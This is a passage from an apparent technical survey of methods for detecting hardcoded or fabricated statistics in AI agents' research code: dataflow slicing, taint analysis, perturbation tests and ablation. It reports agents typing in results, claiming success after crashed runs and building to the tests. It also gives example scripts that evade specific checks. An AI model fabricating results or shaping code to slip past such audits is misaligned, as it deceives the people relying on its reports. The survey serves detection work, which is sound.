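*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses required components to audit agents that reproduce machine-learning papers. Its system, ABE-Ralph, gives the agent a contract before the agent writes any code. The contract is a file in YAML, a plain-text format for structured settings, that lists the paper's claims, datasets, baselines, metrics and computing budget. One example covers a 2020 method for finding text passages that answer a question. The reproduction has to beat an older keyword-based method and should place the correct passage in the top 20 results about 78% of the time, with 73% to 80% accepted.

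After the run, ABE-Ralph checks the metrics, has a language model review the report, and examines the structure of the code. Yu and colleagues write that the structural check builds a call graph (a map of which functions call which) from the program's syntax tree, compares it with the call graph of the original algorithm, and checks that every required component is present. An agent that replaced part of a neural network with a dummy should fail this check.

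The pseudocode in the paper's appendix is much simpler. It opens one file, `main.py`, and searches its syntax tree for each item in the contract's list of critical modules. If it finds them all, the program passes. It doesn't compare call graphs. The only contract the paper prints in full has no such list, so this check can't reject any program under that contract.

Yu and colleagues ran ABE-Ralph on 30 reproductions. They classified 13 as clean and found at least one problem in the other 17, often several.

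| Problem | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | The agent completed 4 of 12 planned conditions |
| Unreported change to the protocol | 6 | It trained a summarisation model from scratch instead of loading the pretrained one |
| Core method or comparison missing | 5 | It queued the baseline methods but never ran them |
| Conclusion reversed at small scale | 4 | A cut-down network beat the full one on limited data |
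| Wrong names in the results file | 2 | It wrote "acc" where the checker expected "accuracy" |

None of the case descriptions mentions a typed-in statistic. The closest case is a run on a system that retrieves documents before answering questions. According to a summary table, the text generator failed and the agent replaced it with a string lookup. But the detailed account of the same run describes a generator that answered from memory when retrieval failed, which is a different fault.

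A structural scan could catch only some of these problems. In one run, the agent left out hard negative mining, a training step that uses wrong answers easily mistaken for right ones. A scan could detect that omission if it checked for the step. In another, all nine training runs on simulated robots crashed, and the report claimed success based on a much simpler task. The code for the robot experiments could be complete and still produce no results, so finding it in a scan would be little evidence that the experiments worked.

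Yu and colleagues don't report precision (the share of flags that are right) or recall (the share of real cases that are flagged) for any of their checks. They count a run as clean if it passes all three, so a run with a shortcut that all three missed would be counted as clean. They report that removing the structural level lowered the system's average score from 44.2 to 42.6 out of 100, but they removed it by deleting instructions about reference code from the agent's prompt. The drop therefore reflects how well the agent worked without that guidance, not how many shortcuts the check detects.

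Shen and colleagues compared their auditing system with human judgements. When the system checked papers' claims against their code without running the code, it found 82% of the repositories with inconsistencies, and its published scores imply that about 59% of its flags were right. A simpler static audit found all of the inconsistent repositories, but it flagged nearly every repository it examined. Both results cover every kind of mismatch between a paper and its code, so neither shows how accurately the audits detect hardcoded numbers alone.

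## Tracing a reported number back through the code

A scan for literal values can find 0.98 in a script, but it doesn't show whether that value reaches the output. Dataflow analysis traces the reported number back through the assignments behind it to see whether they lead to the dataset. The static form of this analysis, like the scan, doesn't run the code.

### Definitions, uses and slices

Each statement in a script defines some variables, by giving them values, and uses others. In version A, `sse = ((y - fit)**2).sum()` defines `sse` and uses `y` and `fit`. A definition reaches a later use if the program can run from one to the other without redefining the variable. The later statement is then data-dependent on the earlier one. A dependence graph has a node for each statement and an arrow for each data dependence.

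The backward slice of a value is the set of statements that can affect it. In *Program Slicing*, Weiser (1981) showed how to compute one automatically, mainly to help programmers debug. For a script without branches, the method takes one pass from bottom to top. It keeps a list of wanted variables, which starts at the print statement with only `r2`. When a statement defines a wanted variable, the method adds the statement to the slice and replaces that variable on the list with the variables the statement uses.

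| Version A, from the bottom up | In the slice? | Wanted variables afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `print(...)` | Start | `r2` |
| `r2 = 1 - sse / ...` | Yes | `sse`, `y` |
| `se = ...` | No | `sse`, `y` |
| `sse = ...` | Yes | `fit`, `y` |
| `fit = ...` | Yes | `slope`, `x`, `y` |
| `slope = ...` | Yes | `sxx`, `x`, `y` |
| `sxx = ...` | Yes | `x`, `y` |
| `n = len(x)` | No | `x`, `y` |
| `x, y = np.loadtxt(...)` | Yes | None |

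The slice ends at the line that reads the data file, so R-squared has a computation path. The slice leaves out the lines for `se` and `n` because R-squared doesn't use them.

The diagram below shows the longest chain in each version's slice, with arrows pointing from a value to what it was made from.

```
A   r2 <- sse <- fit <- slope <- sxx <- x, y <- data.csv

B   r2 <- 0.98

C   r2 <- r2_score(y, fit) <- fit <- slope <- sxx <- x, y <- data.csv
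    r2 <- 0.98                                  (error handler)

D   r2 <- np.random.normal(...) <- 0.98, 0.005
```

Version B still loads the data and computes `sse`, but the slice for `r2` contains neither step. Version D's slice ends at two literals no matter which number the generator draws, so this method catches D even on runs where the literal scan finds no match.

Slicing also catches some invented data. If an agent types four made-up points into the script and fits a line to them, the slice for R-squared is long and contains real arithmetic, but it ends at a list of literals instead of a data file.

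### Taint analysis in reverse

Security engineers usually trace data forwards. They mark data from an untrusted source as tainted, mark every value derived from it too, and check whether tainted values reach places where they could do harm. Pyre's *Pysa (Static Analysis for Security)*, the manual for a tool from Meta, gives the example of a web request whose contents reach Python's `eval` function, which could let an attacker run code on the server.

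In a check for hardcoded results, the dataset is the source and the reported numbers are the sinks. The check raises an alarm when a reported number carries no taint from the dataset, whereas a security tool raises one when taint reaches a sink.

The result of an operation is tainted if any of its operands is tainted, and a literal is untainted. Requiring every operand to be tainted would be too strict, because version A computes R-squared as 1 minus a fraction and the 1 is a literal. The algorithm is short for a script without branches.

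```
taint_check(script, reported):
    tainted = {}
    for each statement "v = expression", in order:
        if expression reads the dataset or uses a variable in tainted:
            add v to tainted
        else:
            remove v from tainted
    for each expression r in reported:
        if r uses no variable in tainted:
            flag r
```

The `remove` line handles scripts that compute R-squared correctly and then overwrite it with `r2 = 0.98`. At a branch, the analysis follows both sides and combines the marks where the two sides rejoin. It re-analyzes the body of a loop until the marks stop changing.

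The analysis needs a summary of each function that records which arguments pass their taint to the return value. Pyre's *Implementation Details* describes how Pysa builds these summaries. Pysa summarises every function, then revisits the callers of any function whose summary has changed, and stops when a complete round changes nothing.

The check also has to treat each reported number as a separate sink. Versions A and B print the slope, its standard error and R-squared in one formatted string, and in Pysa a formatted string takes on the taint of any value inserted into it. If the whole string were one sink, the slope would taint all of Version B's output line, and the check would miss the typed-in R-squared.

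The same problem arises when a script collects its results in a dictionary such as `{"slope": slope, "r2": 0.98}`. Pysa can track the two entries separately. But according to Pyre's *Advanced Topics*, Pysa marks the whole dictionary if it passes through a function whose code isn't available, or if too many entries carry taint. This is cautious in security work, where extra taint causes at most a false alarm, but in the reversed check it hides hardcoded numbers such as the 0.98.

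Lost taint causes false alarms. By default, Pysa does not follow taint from one argument of a function to another. Suppose a script stores its results by calling a helper, `add(results, r2)`, that appends the second argument to the first. The list stays unmarked, so the check flags a properly computed R-squared as hardcoded.

### May depend and must depend

Version C has two definitions of `r2` that can reach the print statement, one from `r2_score` and one from the literal in the error handler. The check's result depends on how it combines them. A "may" analysis marks `r2` as tainted if any path taints it, while a "must" analysis requires every path to taint it.

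| Version | May depend on the data | Must depend on the data |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | No |
| C | Yes | No |
| D | No | No |

Security tools normally use "may" analysis because one dangerous path is enough to justify an alarm. Here the alarm is for a missing path, so a "may" analysis flags a number only if no branch connects it to the data. It flags B and D but passes C, even though C prints the typed-in value on a machine without scikit-learn.

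A "must" analysis flags C everywhere, even on machines where C computes R-squared properly. It also flags a lot of ordinary code, such as this running total.

```python
total = 0
for v in y:
    total += v
```

If `y` were empty, the loop would never run and the literal 0 would reach the output. Because this path leads from a literal to the sink, `total` fails the "must" test.

Running both analyses gives three possible outcomes. A number with no path from the data on any branch is a strong candidate for hardcoding, and a number with a path on every branch passes. If only some branches have a path, the tool can show a reviewer the branch that contains the literal. Only evidence from the run, such as a log or a tracker that carries the taint marks while the script executes, can show which branch produced the number.

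### When the data only choose the literal

Data can influence a number without entering its value.

```python
if slope > 0:
    r2 = 0.98
else:
    r2 = 0.12
```

Each assignment is control-dependent on the condition, meaning that the condition decides whether the assignment runs. The condition uses the slope, so the dataset determines which number the script prints. But no operation computes 0.98 or 0.12 from the data, so both are hardcoded results.

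An analysis that follows only data dependence flags this code, but a full backward slice does not, because it includes conditions as well as assignments. Weiser gives a similar program, which reads a number and writes 1 or 2 depending on the number's size. The condition doesn't change any variable, but it affects what the program writes, so it belongs in the slice.

Ignoring control dependence causes false alarms, though. The following code counts significant results.

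```python
hits = 0
for p in pvalues:
    if p < 0.05:
        hits += 1
```

The only values that enter `hits` are 0, 1 and its own earlier value. The p-values affect the count only through the condition, just as the slope did, but this count is valid. A check flags both examples if it ignores control dependence and passes both if it includes it, so a reviewer has to tell them apart.

Including every condition would also make the check easy to defeat by accident. Suppose version B printed its results only `if se < 1`. The full slice from the print statement would then contain that condition, the calculation of `se` and the line that loads the data. A check that only searched the slice for the data file would pass the typed-in R-squared.

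Kumar, Sanyal and Khedker (2014), in *Sliced Slices*, partly solve this by splitting the backward slice in two. The control slice contains the statements that determine whether the program reaches the chosen line, and the data slice contains those that determine the variable's value once it gets there. For the print statement inside `if se < 1`, the data slice for `r2` is just `r2 = 0.98`, which exposes the literal. The split doesn't help with the choice between 0.98 and 0.12, because there the condition determines the value and so stays in the data slice. Data slices are also quicker to read. In more than half of the cases Kumar and colleagues measured, the data slice was less than a tenth of the program.

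Version C also has a control dependence, because its error handler runs if the import fails or if `r2_score` raises an error, as it does when values are missing. If one y value in the file were `nan`, the script would print nan for the slope and standard error but 0.98 for R-squared. An analysis that counts control dependence could therefore mark the literal 0.98 in the handler as dependent on the data, and pass version C under the "must" test.

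### What existing tools can do

No published dataflow tool seems to target hardcoded statistics. Alfaqeeh and colleagues trace the numbers in AI-written papers to the result files that the agents saved, but not through the code. Several tools built for other purposes contain the necessary machinery.

The tool closest in subject matter detects leakage of test data into model training. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a script that generates random numbers with random labels. No model should predict these labels with more than about 50% accuracy, but the script reports 76% because it used the test rows when choosing which columns to keep.

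Their analyser first translates a notebook's Python code into logical facts, such as which variable gets its value from which. It then infers each variable's type and works out which names can refer to the same object. The team went through the documentation of common libraries and labelled functions by hand, separating those that handle each row independently, such as filling a gap with a fixed value, from those that combine rows, such as taking a mean. The analyser reports leakage if it finds, for example, a path from the test data through a row-combining function into the training data.

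To measure the analyser's accuracy, one researcher labelled 100 randomly chosen GitHub notebooks and consulted a data scientist on the team wherever the labels differed from the analyser's output. Seven of the human labels were wrong. The analyser could process 94 of the notebooks. It reported 41 problems, of which 40 were real (a precision of 97.6%), and missed 19 others (a recall of 67.8%). Across all three kinds of leakage, 92.9% of its yes-or-no results were correct. It took about three seconds per notebook, so the team could run it on more than 100,000, and it reported leakage in nearly 30% of them.

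These results show that dataflow analysis can handle ordinary data-science code. In notebooks with preprocessing leakage, an average of 293 lines separated the operation that leaked information from the place where the model used it. The analysis is worth automating because it is hard to follow a variable by eye across that many lines.

The misses matter more for a reversed check. Six of the 19 involved libraries that the analyser didn't support, and three involved a model that the notebook saved and reloaded. In both cases the analyser lost track of the data. This causes a leakage detector to miss a problem, but it would cause a check for hardcoded results to raise a false alarm, because a properly computed number would seem to have no source in the code. High precision in detecting leakage therefore doesn't imply high precision in detecting hardcoded results.

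*PyFlow* (Gu, Yan and Yao, 2026) describes a newer and more general framework, whose solver answers dataflow questions by searching a large graph. Each point in the graph pairs a place in the program with a fact, such as "`query` carries taint here", and the fact holds if the search can reach that point. A developer supplies only the rules for a particular analysis. The framework includes a backward solver suitable for slicing. It also assumes that any function call may raise an error and includes a path from the call to the matching handler, as version C requires.

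Gu and colleagues tested PyFlow on two benchmarks of security flaws. One contains 240 programs, half with a flaw that a language model inserted and half with the flaw repaired. The other contains 108 publicly recorded vulnerabilities from 62 open-source projects, plus the repaired versions where they exist. The table shows five of the nine tools they compared.

| Tool | Precision, synthetic | Recall, synthetic | Precision, real | Recall, real |
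|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyFlow | 83.7% | 85.8% | 71.2% | 48.1% |
| Semgrep | 83.2% | 65.8% | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| Snyk | 91.2% | 70.5% | 80.0% | 11.9% |
| CodeQL | 84.5% | 40.8% | 72.3% | 31.8% |
| Pysa | 60.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PyFlow had the highest recall on both benchmarks. The paper's text also credits it with the best precision on the synthetic programs, but the paper's results show four tools with higher precision. Pysa reported nothing on the real projects, but this is weak evidence about its engine because Pysa depends on users to define sources and sinks, while the other tools ran with their default settings.

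Even the best tool missed more than half of the real vulnerabilities, partly because of timeouts. PyFlow failed to finish analyzing 45 of the 206 program versions within ten minutes, and Gu and colleagues counted those runs as finding nothing. Most analysis scripts are much smaller than these projects, so timeouts should be rarer, but nobody seems to have measured PyFlow on them.

*Supporting the Comprehension of Data Analysis Scripts* (Sihler, Gerstl and colleagues, 2026) presents flowR as an aid for researchers reading unfamiliar R scripts. flowR computes backward slices, and forward slices that show everything a given input affects. Combining the two, which is called chopping, leaves only the code that connects a chosen input to a chosen output. If the result for a data file and a reported statistic were empty, flowR would have found no computation path between them.

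Ulm University's *Statically Analyzing the Dataflow of R Programs* reports that flowR's slices produced the same output as the full script 99.7% of the time in a test on 779 chosen points in real scripts. On 4,230 scripts published alongside research papers, the analysis took about 0.6 seconds on average. FlowR also has ten rules for spotting common problems, including random numbers drawn without a fixed seed. An R translation of version D would probably trigger that rule, but the rule is meant to make results reproducible, and a fabricated number with a fixed seed would satisfy it.

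### Where the trail breaks

Most analysis scripts run their main computations inside libraries, whose code is often unavailable to the analyser or written in another language. For example, an agent might fit the regression line with a general-purpose optimiser from SciPy, a scientific library.

```python
def loss(b):
    return ((y - b[0] - b[1] * x)**2).sum()

slope = minimize(loss, [0, 0]).x[1]
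```

The call to `minimize` contains a function name and two zeros. The data enter only when the optimiser calls `loss` inside SciPy. Without a summary stating that `minimize` calls its first argument and uses the result, the analysis finds no path from the data to the slope and flags a sound estimate. Dolby, Shinnar and colleagues (2018) met the same problem in *Ariadne* with machine-learning code, where a script passes its model function to TensorFlow, which calls it later. They wrote descriptions of TensorFlow's functions by hand to restore the missing connection.

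If taint enters a function whose code Pysa can't access, Pysa marks the return value as tainted by default. According to the Pyre manual, this prevents missed flows but causes false alarms. A check for hardcoded results flags numbers that taint doesn't reach, so the same default prevents false alarms but causes missed hardcoded values. For example, if a compiled function took `y` as an argument and always returned 0.98, its result would be marked as tainted and pass the check.

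Language models may reduce the work of writing summaries. In *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, 2026), a model drafts the summary of a library function and a separate algorithm tries to prove that the summary omits no flow. In a test of 97 drafts for Go code, the algorithm succeeded for 93% of the functions. The reversed check also needs summaries with no extra flows, since an extra flow could hide a literal. The proved drafts did well on this too, adding no new false alarms in the security tests.

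Python also lets a program choose variable names while it runs.

```python
r2 = 1 - sse / ((y - y.mean())**2).sum()
globals()["r" + "2"] = 0.98
```

The second line replaces the computed R-squared with a literal, but `r2` never appears in it as a variable. An analyser that doesn't resolve the name will wrongly trace the printed value to the first definition. Gu and colleagues attribute some of PyFlow's misses to `setattr`, a function that sets an object attribute whose name is supplied as text. R also complicates tracing, for example by delaying the evaluation of a function's arguments until they are used.

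Notebook cells may not have run in the order they appear on the page. Suppose one cell contains the R-squared formula and the next contains `r2 = 0.98`. Running them in page order overwrites the computed value with the literal, but if the agent ran the second cell first, it printed the computed value. An agent can also run a cell containing the literal, replace the literal with the formula, and save the notebook without rerunning the cell. The notebook then shows a sound computation above an output that came from the typed-in number. The leakage analyser has the same limitation, since it can't detect cells that someone edited and ran repeatedly.

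Many analyses span several scripts. One might fit the model and save its results, while a second loads them and prints the table.

```python
# table.py
r2 = json.load(open("results.json"))["r2"]
```

If the check treats every file as a data source, it passes this number even if the agent typed 0.98 into `results.json`. If the check accepts only `data.csv` as a source, it flags the number even when the first script computed it. To handle both cases correctly, the analysis must match the file one script writes with the file another reads. *The algebra and machine representation of statistical models* (2020), which describes a system for recording what data-science code does, notes that a more complete version would have to track data between programs as well as within them.

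The trail can also cross into another language. A Python script may hand the regression to R and read back the answer.

```python
out = subprocess.run(["Rscript", "fit.R", "data.csv"],
                     capture_output=True, text=True).stdout
r2 = float(out)
```

A Python analyser treats the arguments as three pieces of text. The Python code would be the same whether `fit.R` fits the regression or contains only `cat(0.98)`. A tool such as flowR could analyse the R code, but another step would still have to combine its results with the Python analyser's. Tracing a call to Stata, a commercial statistics program, would also require an analyser for Stata's language.

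An agent that wanted to avoid detection could also exploit any of these gaps. Yang and colleagues say their analyser is easy to trick, for example by storing data in a file and loading it again, and that closing every such loophole would probably produce too many false alarms to be practical.

### Dependence in the text and dependence in behaviour

Even a perfect trace through the code wouldn't show that the data make any difference to the result.

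```python
r2 = 0.98 + 0 * y.sum()
```

This line uses `y`, so `r2` carries taint and its slice leads back to the data file. But the script prints 0.98 for any ordinary dataset, because the data appears in the formula without affecting the result. An analyser could have a special rule for multiplication by zero, but `0.98 + (y - y).sum()` would need another rule. The line `r2 = 0.9 + n / 50` also passes, though its result varies only with the number of rows, which has nothing to do with how well the regression line fits.

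The following script shows that no set of special rules can cover every case. `P` is any program that takes no input, and `halts_within` runs it for a limited number of steps and reports whether it stopped.

```python
r2 = 0.98
if halts_within(P, len(x)):
    r2 = 0.97
```

This script always finishes, because it runs `P` for only as many steps as the dataset has rows. If `P` never stops, the script prints 0.98 for every dataset. If `P` stops after 1,000 steps, the script prints 0.97 for datasets with at least 1,000 rows and 0.98 for smaller ones. An algorithm that could always tell whether the printed number depends on the data could therefore tell whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Weiser used a similar argument to show that no algorithm can always find the smallest possible slice.

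Rice's theorem, published in 1953, generalises the result to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. Two such properties are "the reported R-squared changes with the dataset" and "the reported R-squared is correct".

The theorem rules out a tool that returns the right answer for every script, so every real tool must sometimes be wrong, fail to finish or leave a case undecided. Individual scripts can still be decided. For example, a reader can see that version B prints a constant R-squared, and a tool can prove it.

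Dataflow analysis errs mainly by reporting that a number depends on the dataset when it doesn't. If the analysis has correct summaries for all the code involved and finds no path from the dataset to the number, through either values or conditions, the number cannot change with the data. If it finds a path, that proves only that the number could change.

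## Rerunning the code, and running it on altered data

An auditor can run the script to see what it prints, then run it on different data to see whether the number changes.

### Rerunning the script unchanged

In plain re-execution, the auditor runs the agent's script again on the same data and compares the output with the report. If the report gives an R-squared of 0.91 but the script prints 0.98, the agent may have copied the number from an earlier run, edited the script afterwards, or typed 0.91 straight into the report.

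Version B passes this check because it prints 0.98 every time. Kohler and colleagues searched agents' scripts for typed-in results, which would also print unchanged on every rerun.

Version C can pass a rerun even if the reported result was hardcoded. Suppose the agent's machine lacked scikit-learn, so the reported 0.98 was the hardcoded value. An auditor who has the library will compute 0.98 from the data and conclude that the report was sound. Only a rerun in the agent's original software environment would use the hardcoded value again.

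Version D draws its R-squared at random, so two runs print different values about half the time. But a mismatch is weak evidence of fabrication, because many honest analyses also use random numbers, and different library versions can change the last digits. If the agent fixed the random seed, D prints the same value every time.

### Following marks while the script runs

Run-time taint tracking applies the taint marks from the previous section to one execution of the script. In version A, `x` and `y` receive marks when the data load, and those marks reach `r2` before the print statement runs. In versions B and D, `r2` has no mark.

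The tracker also handles version C correctly on either machine, because it follows whichever branch ran. It can handle `globals()["r" + "2"] = 0.98` too, since it follows values and doesn't need to work out variable names in advance. But the result holds only for that run and that input, as Copik, Wicki and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Clean Performance Models from Tainted Programs*. If the tracker passes version C on one machine, that result gives no information about the literal in the handler.

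This is fairly simple to implement in Python. *DjangoChecker* (2020), a tool for finding security flaws in websites, defines variants of Python's basic types that behave like ordinary text or numbers but pass a mark on to values computed from them. The code below applies the same idea to decimal numbers.

```python
class Marked(float):
    def __mul__(self, other):
        return Marked(float(self) * other)

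a = Marked(2.0) * 3           # 6.0, still marked
b = math.sqrt(Marked(4.0))    # 2.0, mark lost
c = np.array([Marked(2.0)])   # plain numbers, mark lost
```

Multiplication goes through the new class, which marks the result. But `math.sqrt` is compiled C code that returns an ordinary number, and NumPy copies values into memory that has no room for marks. Version A keeps its data in NumPy arrays from the first line, so this tracker would lose every mark and flag all three statistics. A usable version would have to mark whole arrays and wrap every library function that handles them.

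Another option is to follow the data into the compiled code. In *PolyCruise*, Li, Ming and colleagues built a tracker that works across Python and C. It reached 93.5% precision and 100% recall on their own test programs and found previously unknown security flaws in real software, including NumPy. It made 12 real systems run 2.7 to 12 times slower, which is tolerable for a regression on four data points but not for a week of model training.

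Most trackers also ignore control dependence. According to *Neutaint* (2019), they do so because following it slows programs down and causes false positives in security work. In an analysis script, such a tracker would leave a legitimate count of significant p-values unmarked.

Even a perfect tracker would show only that a value depends on the data, not how. It would mark the result of `r2 = 0.98 + 0 * y.sum()` as dependent on the data, even though the sum is multiplied by zero.

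### Altering the data and predicting the result

In a perturbation test, the auditor alters the dataset, works out how a genuine statistic would change, reruns the script, and compares the output with that prediction. The auditor doesn't need to trace the data through the code.

```
perturbation_test(script, data, alter, predict):
    before = run(script, data)
    after  = run(script, alter(data))
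    for each reported statistic s:
        if after[s] differs from predict(s, before, data, alter):
            flag s
```

Software engineers have long used a similar method called metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) describes it as a way to test scientific and machine-learning software when nobody knows the correct output. For example, a tester who doesn't know the correct slope of a regression line still knows that doubling every y value must double the slope. *Optimizing Metamorphic Testing* (2024) uses 11 such relations for linear regression, which involve adding points and rescaling, shifting or reordering the data.

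Doubling y in the four-point regression changes the slope to 2.80 and the standard error to 0.28, but leaves R-squared at 0.98 because R-squared is a ratio of two sums of squares, and doubling y multiplies both by four. Version B also prints 2.80, 0.28 and 0.98, so this alteration can't expose it.

Deleting the last row leaves the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5). The slope becomes 1.50 and R-squared becomes 0.96. Version B prints the new slope but still prints 0.98 for R-squared, so the test flags it.

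The table shows what a correct script prints after each alteration. It includes the mean of y because many analyses report it, although version A doesn't.

| Alteration | Slope | Standard error | R-squared | Mean of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 4.00 |
| Double every y | 2.80 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 8.00 |
| Double every x | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 4.00 |
| Add 10 to every y | 1.40 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 14.00 |
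| Reorder whole rows | 1.40 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 4.00 |
| Shuffle y alone (swap 3 and 5) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Delete the last row | 1.50 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 3.33 |
| Duplicate every row | 1.40 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 4.00 |
| Duplicate the last row | 1.38 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 4.40 |

Only shuffling y and deleting a row visibly change R-squared, and shuffling changes it much more. In a large dataset, a shuffle destroys nearly all of the relationship. The average R-squared over all possible shuffles is 1/(n − 1), or about 0.001 for 1,000 rows, so a script that still prints 0.98 is probably not computing it from the shuffled data. With only four rows, a shuffle can leave R-squared the same by chance, because two of the 24 possible orders of y, the original and its exact reverse, give 0.98.

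Shuffling a column can't expose a typed-in mean, because the column still contains the same values. Shifting the column can, but it doesn't change the regression statistics, so it can't show whether those were typed in. An auditor therefore has to choose alterations for each statistic. *Exploring a Test Data-Driven Method for Selecting and Constraining Metamorphic Relations* (2023) lists general rules for how simple numerical functions respond to altered inputs. The rule that multiplying the inputs by a positive constant never lowers the output applied to 24 of 25 functions, but the rule that adding an element never lowers the output applied to only 14.

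For scaling and shifting, the auditor can calculate the expected new value from the old one with algebra. For deletion and shuffling, the auditor usually needs a second, trusted implementation, though the script's other output is sometimes enough. After the deletion, for example, version B prints a slope of 1.50 and a standard error of 0.29. These imply an R-squared of 0.96 by the formula t²/(t² + n − 2), but version B prints 0.98.

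Altering the data in a way that shouldn't change a result can also expose a hardcoded value. The previous section included a script that sets R-squared to 0.98 if the slope is positive and to 0.12 otherwise. Multiplying every y by −1 reverses the sign of the slope but shouldn't affect R-squared, yet the script's output changes from 0.98 to 0.12.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer introduced a formal version of this comparison in 1982, as a security property called noninterference. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) states it for a program P that takes a secret input H and a public input L. The program has the property if, for every public input and every pair of secrets,

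P(H₁, L) = P(H₂, L).

An attacker who sees the output of such a program learns nothing about the secret. To apply the definition to an analysis script, let H be the dataset, L everything else the script uses, including its settings and random seed, and the output one reported statistic. Security engineers want noninterference to hold, but a reported statistic should violate it by depending on the dataset. Version B's R-squared does not depend on the dataset.

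Noninterference is defined over pairs of runs, so a single run can't show whether it holds. One pair is enough to disprove it, because if only the data changes and the result changes too, the data must have affected the result. A changed result is therefore stronger evidence of that effect than a path through the code.

Security researchers have also used the comparison to find data flows that code analysis misses. In *Detecting Information Flow by Mutating Input Data*, Mathis, Avdiienko and colleagues changed the values that Android apps read from sensitive sources and watched for changes in what the apps sent out. In 20 real apps, they found 75 flows that FlowDroid, a popular static tool, had missed. The method doesn't trace the data's path, so it works even when apps use compiled libraries or obscure code.

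An unchanged result is less conclusive about the script as a whole. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) proves that no analysis based only on inputs and outputs can soundly conclude that a program has noninterference, because another program could behave identically on every input tried and differently on the next.

The auditor doesn't need to prove noninterference. If R-squared should have fallen to 0.50 but the script printed 0.98, it did not compute R-squared correctly on that dataset, whatever it does on others.

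The opposite inference is riskier, because a number can change without being the right statistic. A script that reports the correlation coefficient under the label R-squared prints 0.99 on the original data and 0.98 after the deletion, so it would pass a test that checks only whether the number changed. The line `r2 = 0.9 + n / 50` is harder to catch, because it gives 0.98 for four rows and 0.96 for three, matching the correct value both before and after the deletion. Shuffling y exposes it, since the row count stays at four and the line still gives 0.98, while the correct value drops to 0.50.

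### Where the test goes wrong

Some statistics stay the same when the data change, even if the code really computes them. Changing the largest y from 6 to 60 leaves the median at 4, and a p-value can change a great deal and still be reported as "< .001". Rounding can also hide a change. Duplicating the last row raises R-squared from 0.9800 to 0.9844, which still prints as 0.98, so the auditor should compare unrounded values or make a larger change to the data.

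Altering the data in more than one way can reveal dependences that a single alteration misses. *HashMTI* (Kong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) infers which input bytes affect a program's variables by changing the bytes one at a time. Some operations give the same output for several inputs, which can hide a real dependence. Changing selected bytes a second time, in a different way, accounted for between 3% and 35% of all the dependences the tool found.

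Random numbers can make a script appear to respond to the data when it doesn't. If version D prints 0.98 on the original data and 0.97 after the deletion, the change came from the random generator. With the same seed in both runs, D prints the same number twice and fails the test. But a fixed seed isn't always enough. Deleting one row can change which rows a script randomly assigns to its test set, and that may change an accuracy score more than the deletion itself does. The auditor then has to run the script many times on each dataset and compare the two sets of results.

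Scripts also save intermediate results to avoid repeating slow steps. If a script loads a model it saved earlier, altering `data.csv` doesn't change the output, and every statistic looks hardcoded. Running the test in a clean directory prevents this. The other statistics also serve as a control. Version B's slope changes from 1.40 to 1.50 after the deletion, so the script must have read the new file.

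Altered data can crash a script, for instance because it expects a certain number of rows, and the auditor then has no number to compare. Formal definitions also leave out such cases. The one in *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014) covers only pairs of runs that both finish. Version C causes a subtler problem. If an alteration makes `r2_score` fail, the script's error handler prints the literal, even if the script computed the original result properly.

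The reverse can also happen and is harder to notice. A script might run out of memory on the full dataset and report a typed-in value instead. If the auditor tests the script on a smaller sample to save time, the calculation succeeds, every statistic responds as predicted, and the script passes, even though the number in the report was typed in. An agent could also write a script that does this on purpose.

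```python
r2 = 1 - sse / ((y - y.mean())**2).sum()
if y.sum() == 16:
    r2 = 0.98
```

The script replaces the computed value with the literal only when the y values add up to 16, as they do in the original data. Deleting the last row exposes version B but not this script, because the total changes and the script then prints the correct value. Shuffling y exposes this script because the total stays at 16, so it prints 0.98 when the correct value is 0.50. If the condition compared the whole column with the original instead, shuffling would not expose the script either. Taint tracking on the original run would still find that `r2` has no mark, provided it ignores control dependence.

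Every alteration requires another run, which may take hours or use a lot of computing time. When many agents attempt the same task, an auditor can at least reuse the tests. Yao and colleagues did this with coding benchmarks. Their system writes new tests for solutions that have already passed, and it accepts a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it, which removes many wrong predictions. It found violations of the task's requirements in 1,545 of 4,487 passing solutions (34.4%). A cheaper variant audited a sample of solutions in depth and ran the resulting tests on the rest. On three of the five benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the violations at 15.4% of the cost. These figures cover all kinds of violations, with no separate rate for hardcoded values.

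### Disabling part of the code

An auditor can also alter the script instead of the data. In a no-op ablation, the auditor replaces a piece of code with something that does nothing useful, then reruns the program. If the results stay the same, that piece did not produce them.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) used ablation to check whether coding agents had delivered what they were asked for. The agents had to rebuild a data table for web pages as a reusable library. The researchers scored them with 222 behavioural tests, which had to run on a demonstration page because a library shows nothing by itself. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run the tests while they worked. Some of these agents wrote the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and either left the library unused or never wrote that behaviour into it.

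Ma and colleagues first inspected the source code and found 12 library components that the demonstration pages never called. They then emptied the main method of each one and reran the relevant tests. No score changed, and in one run, for example, the column-resizing component still passed 29 of 29 tests. As controls, they did the same to three components that their inspection had classified as in use, and the scores fell from 29 to 17, from 34 to 19 and from 34 to 27. The controls show that the edit could make tests fail.

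The test was designed to detect unused library code, but it is easy to apply to invented statistics too. In the regression script, an auditor could replace the line that computes the fitted values with `fit = 0 * x`. Version A then prints an R-squared of −6.40, because predicting zero for every point is much worse than predicting the mean. Version C prints the same value if scikit-learn is installed, while Version B still prints 0.98.

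Ablation is useful when there is no dataset to alter. In the physics task described earlier, disabling the quantum simulation would have left the figures unchanged, because the agent drew them from typed-in decay curves. But the auditor has to disable the right piece of code. Setting `sse = 0` changes R-squared in version A but not in version C, which computes it directly from `y` and `fit`.

### Rerunning the whole agent

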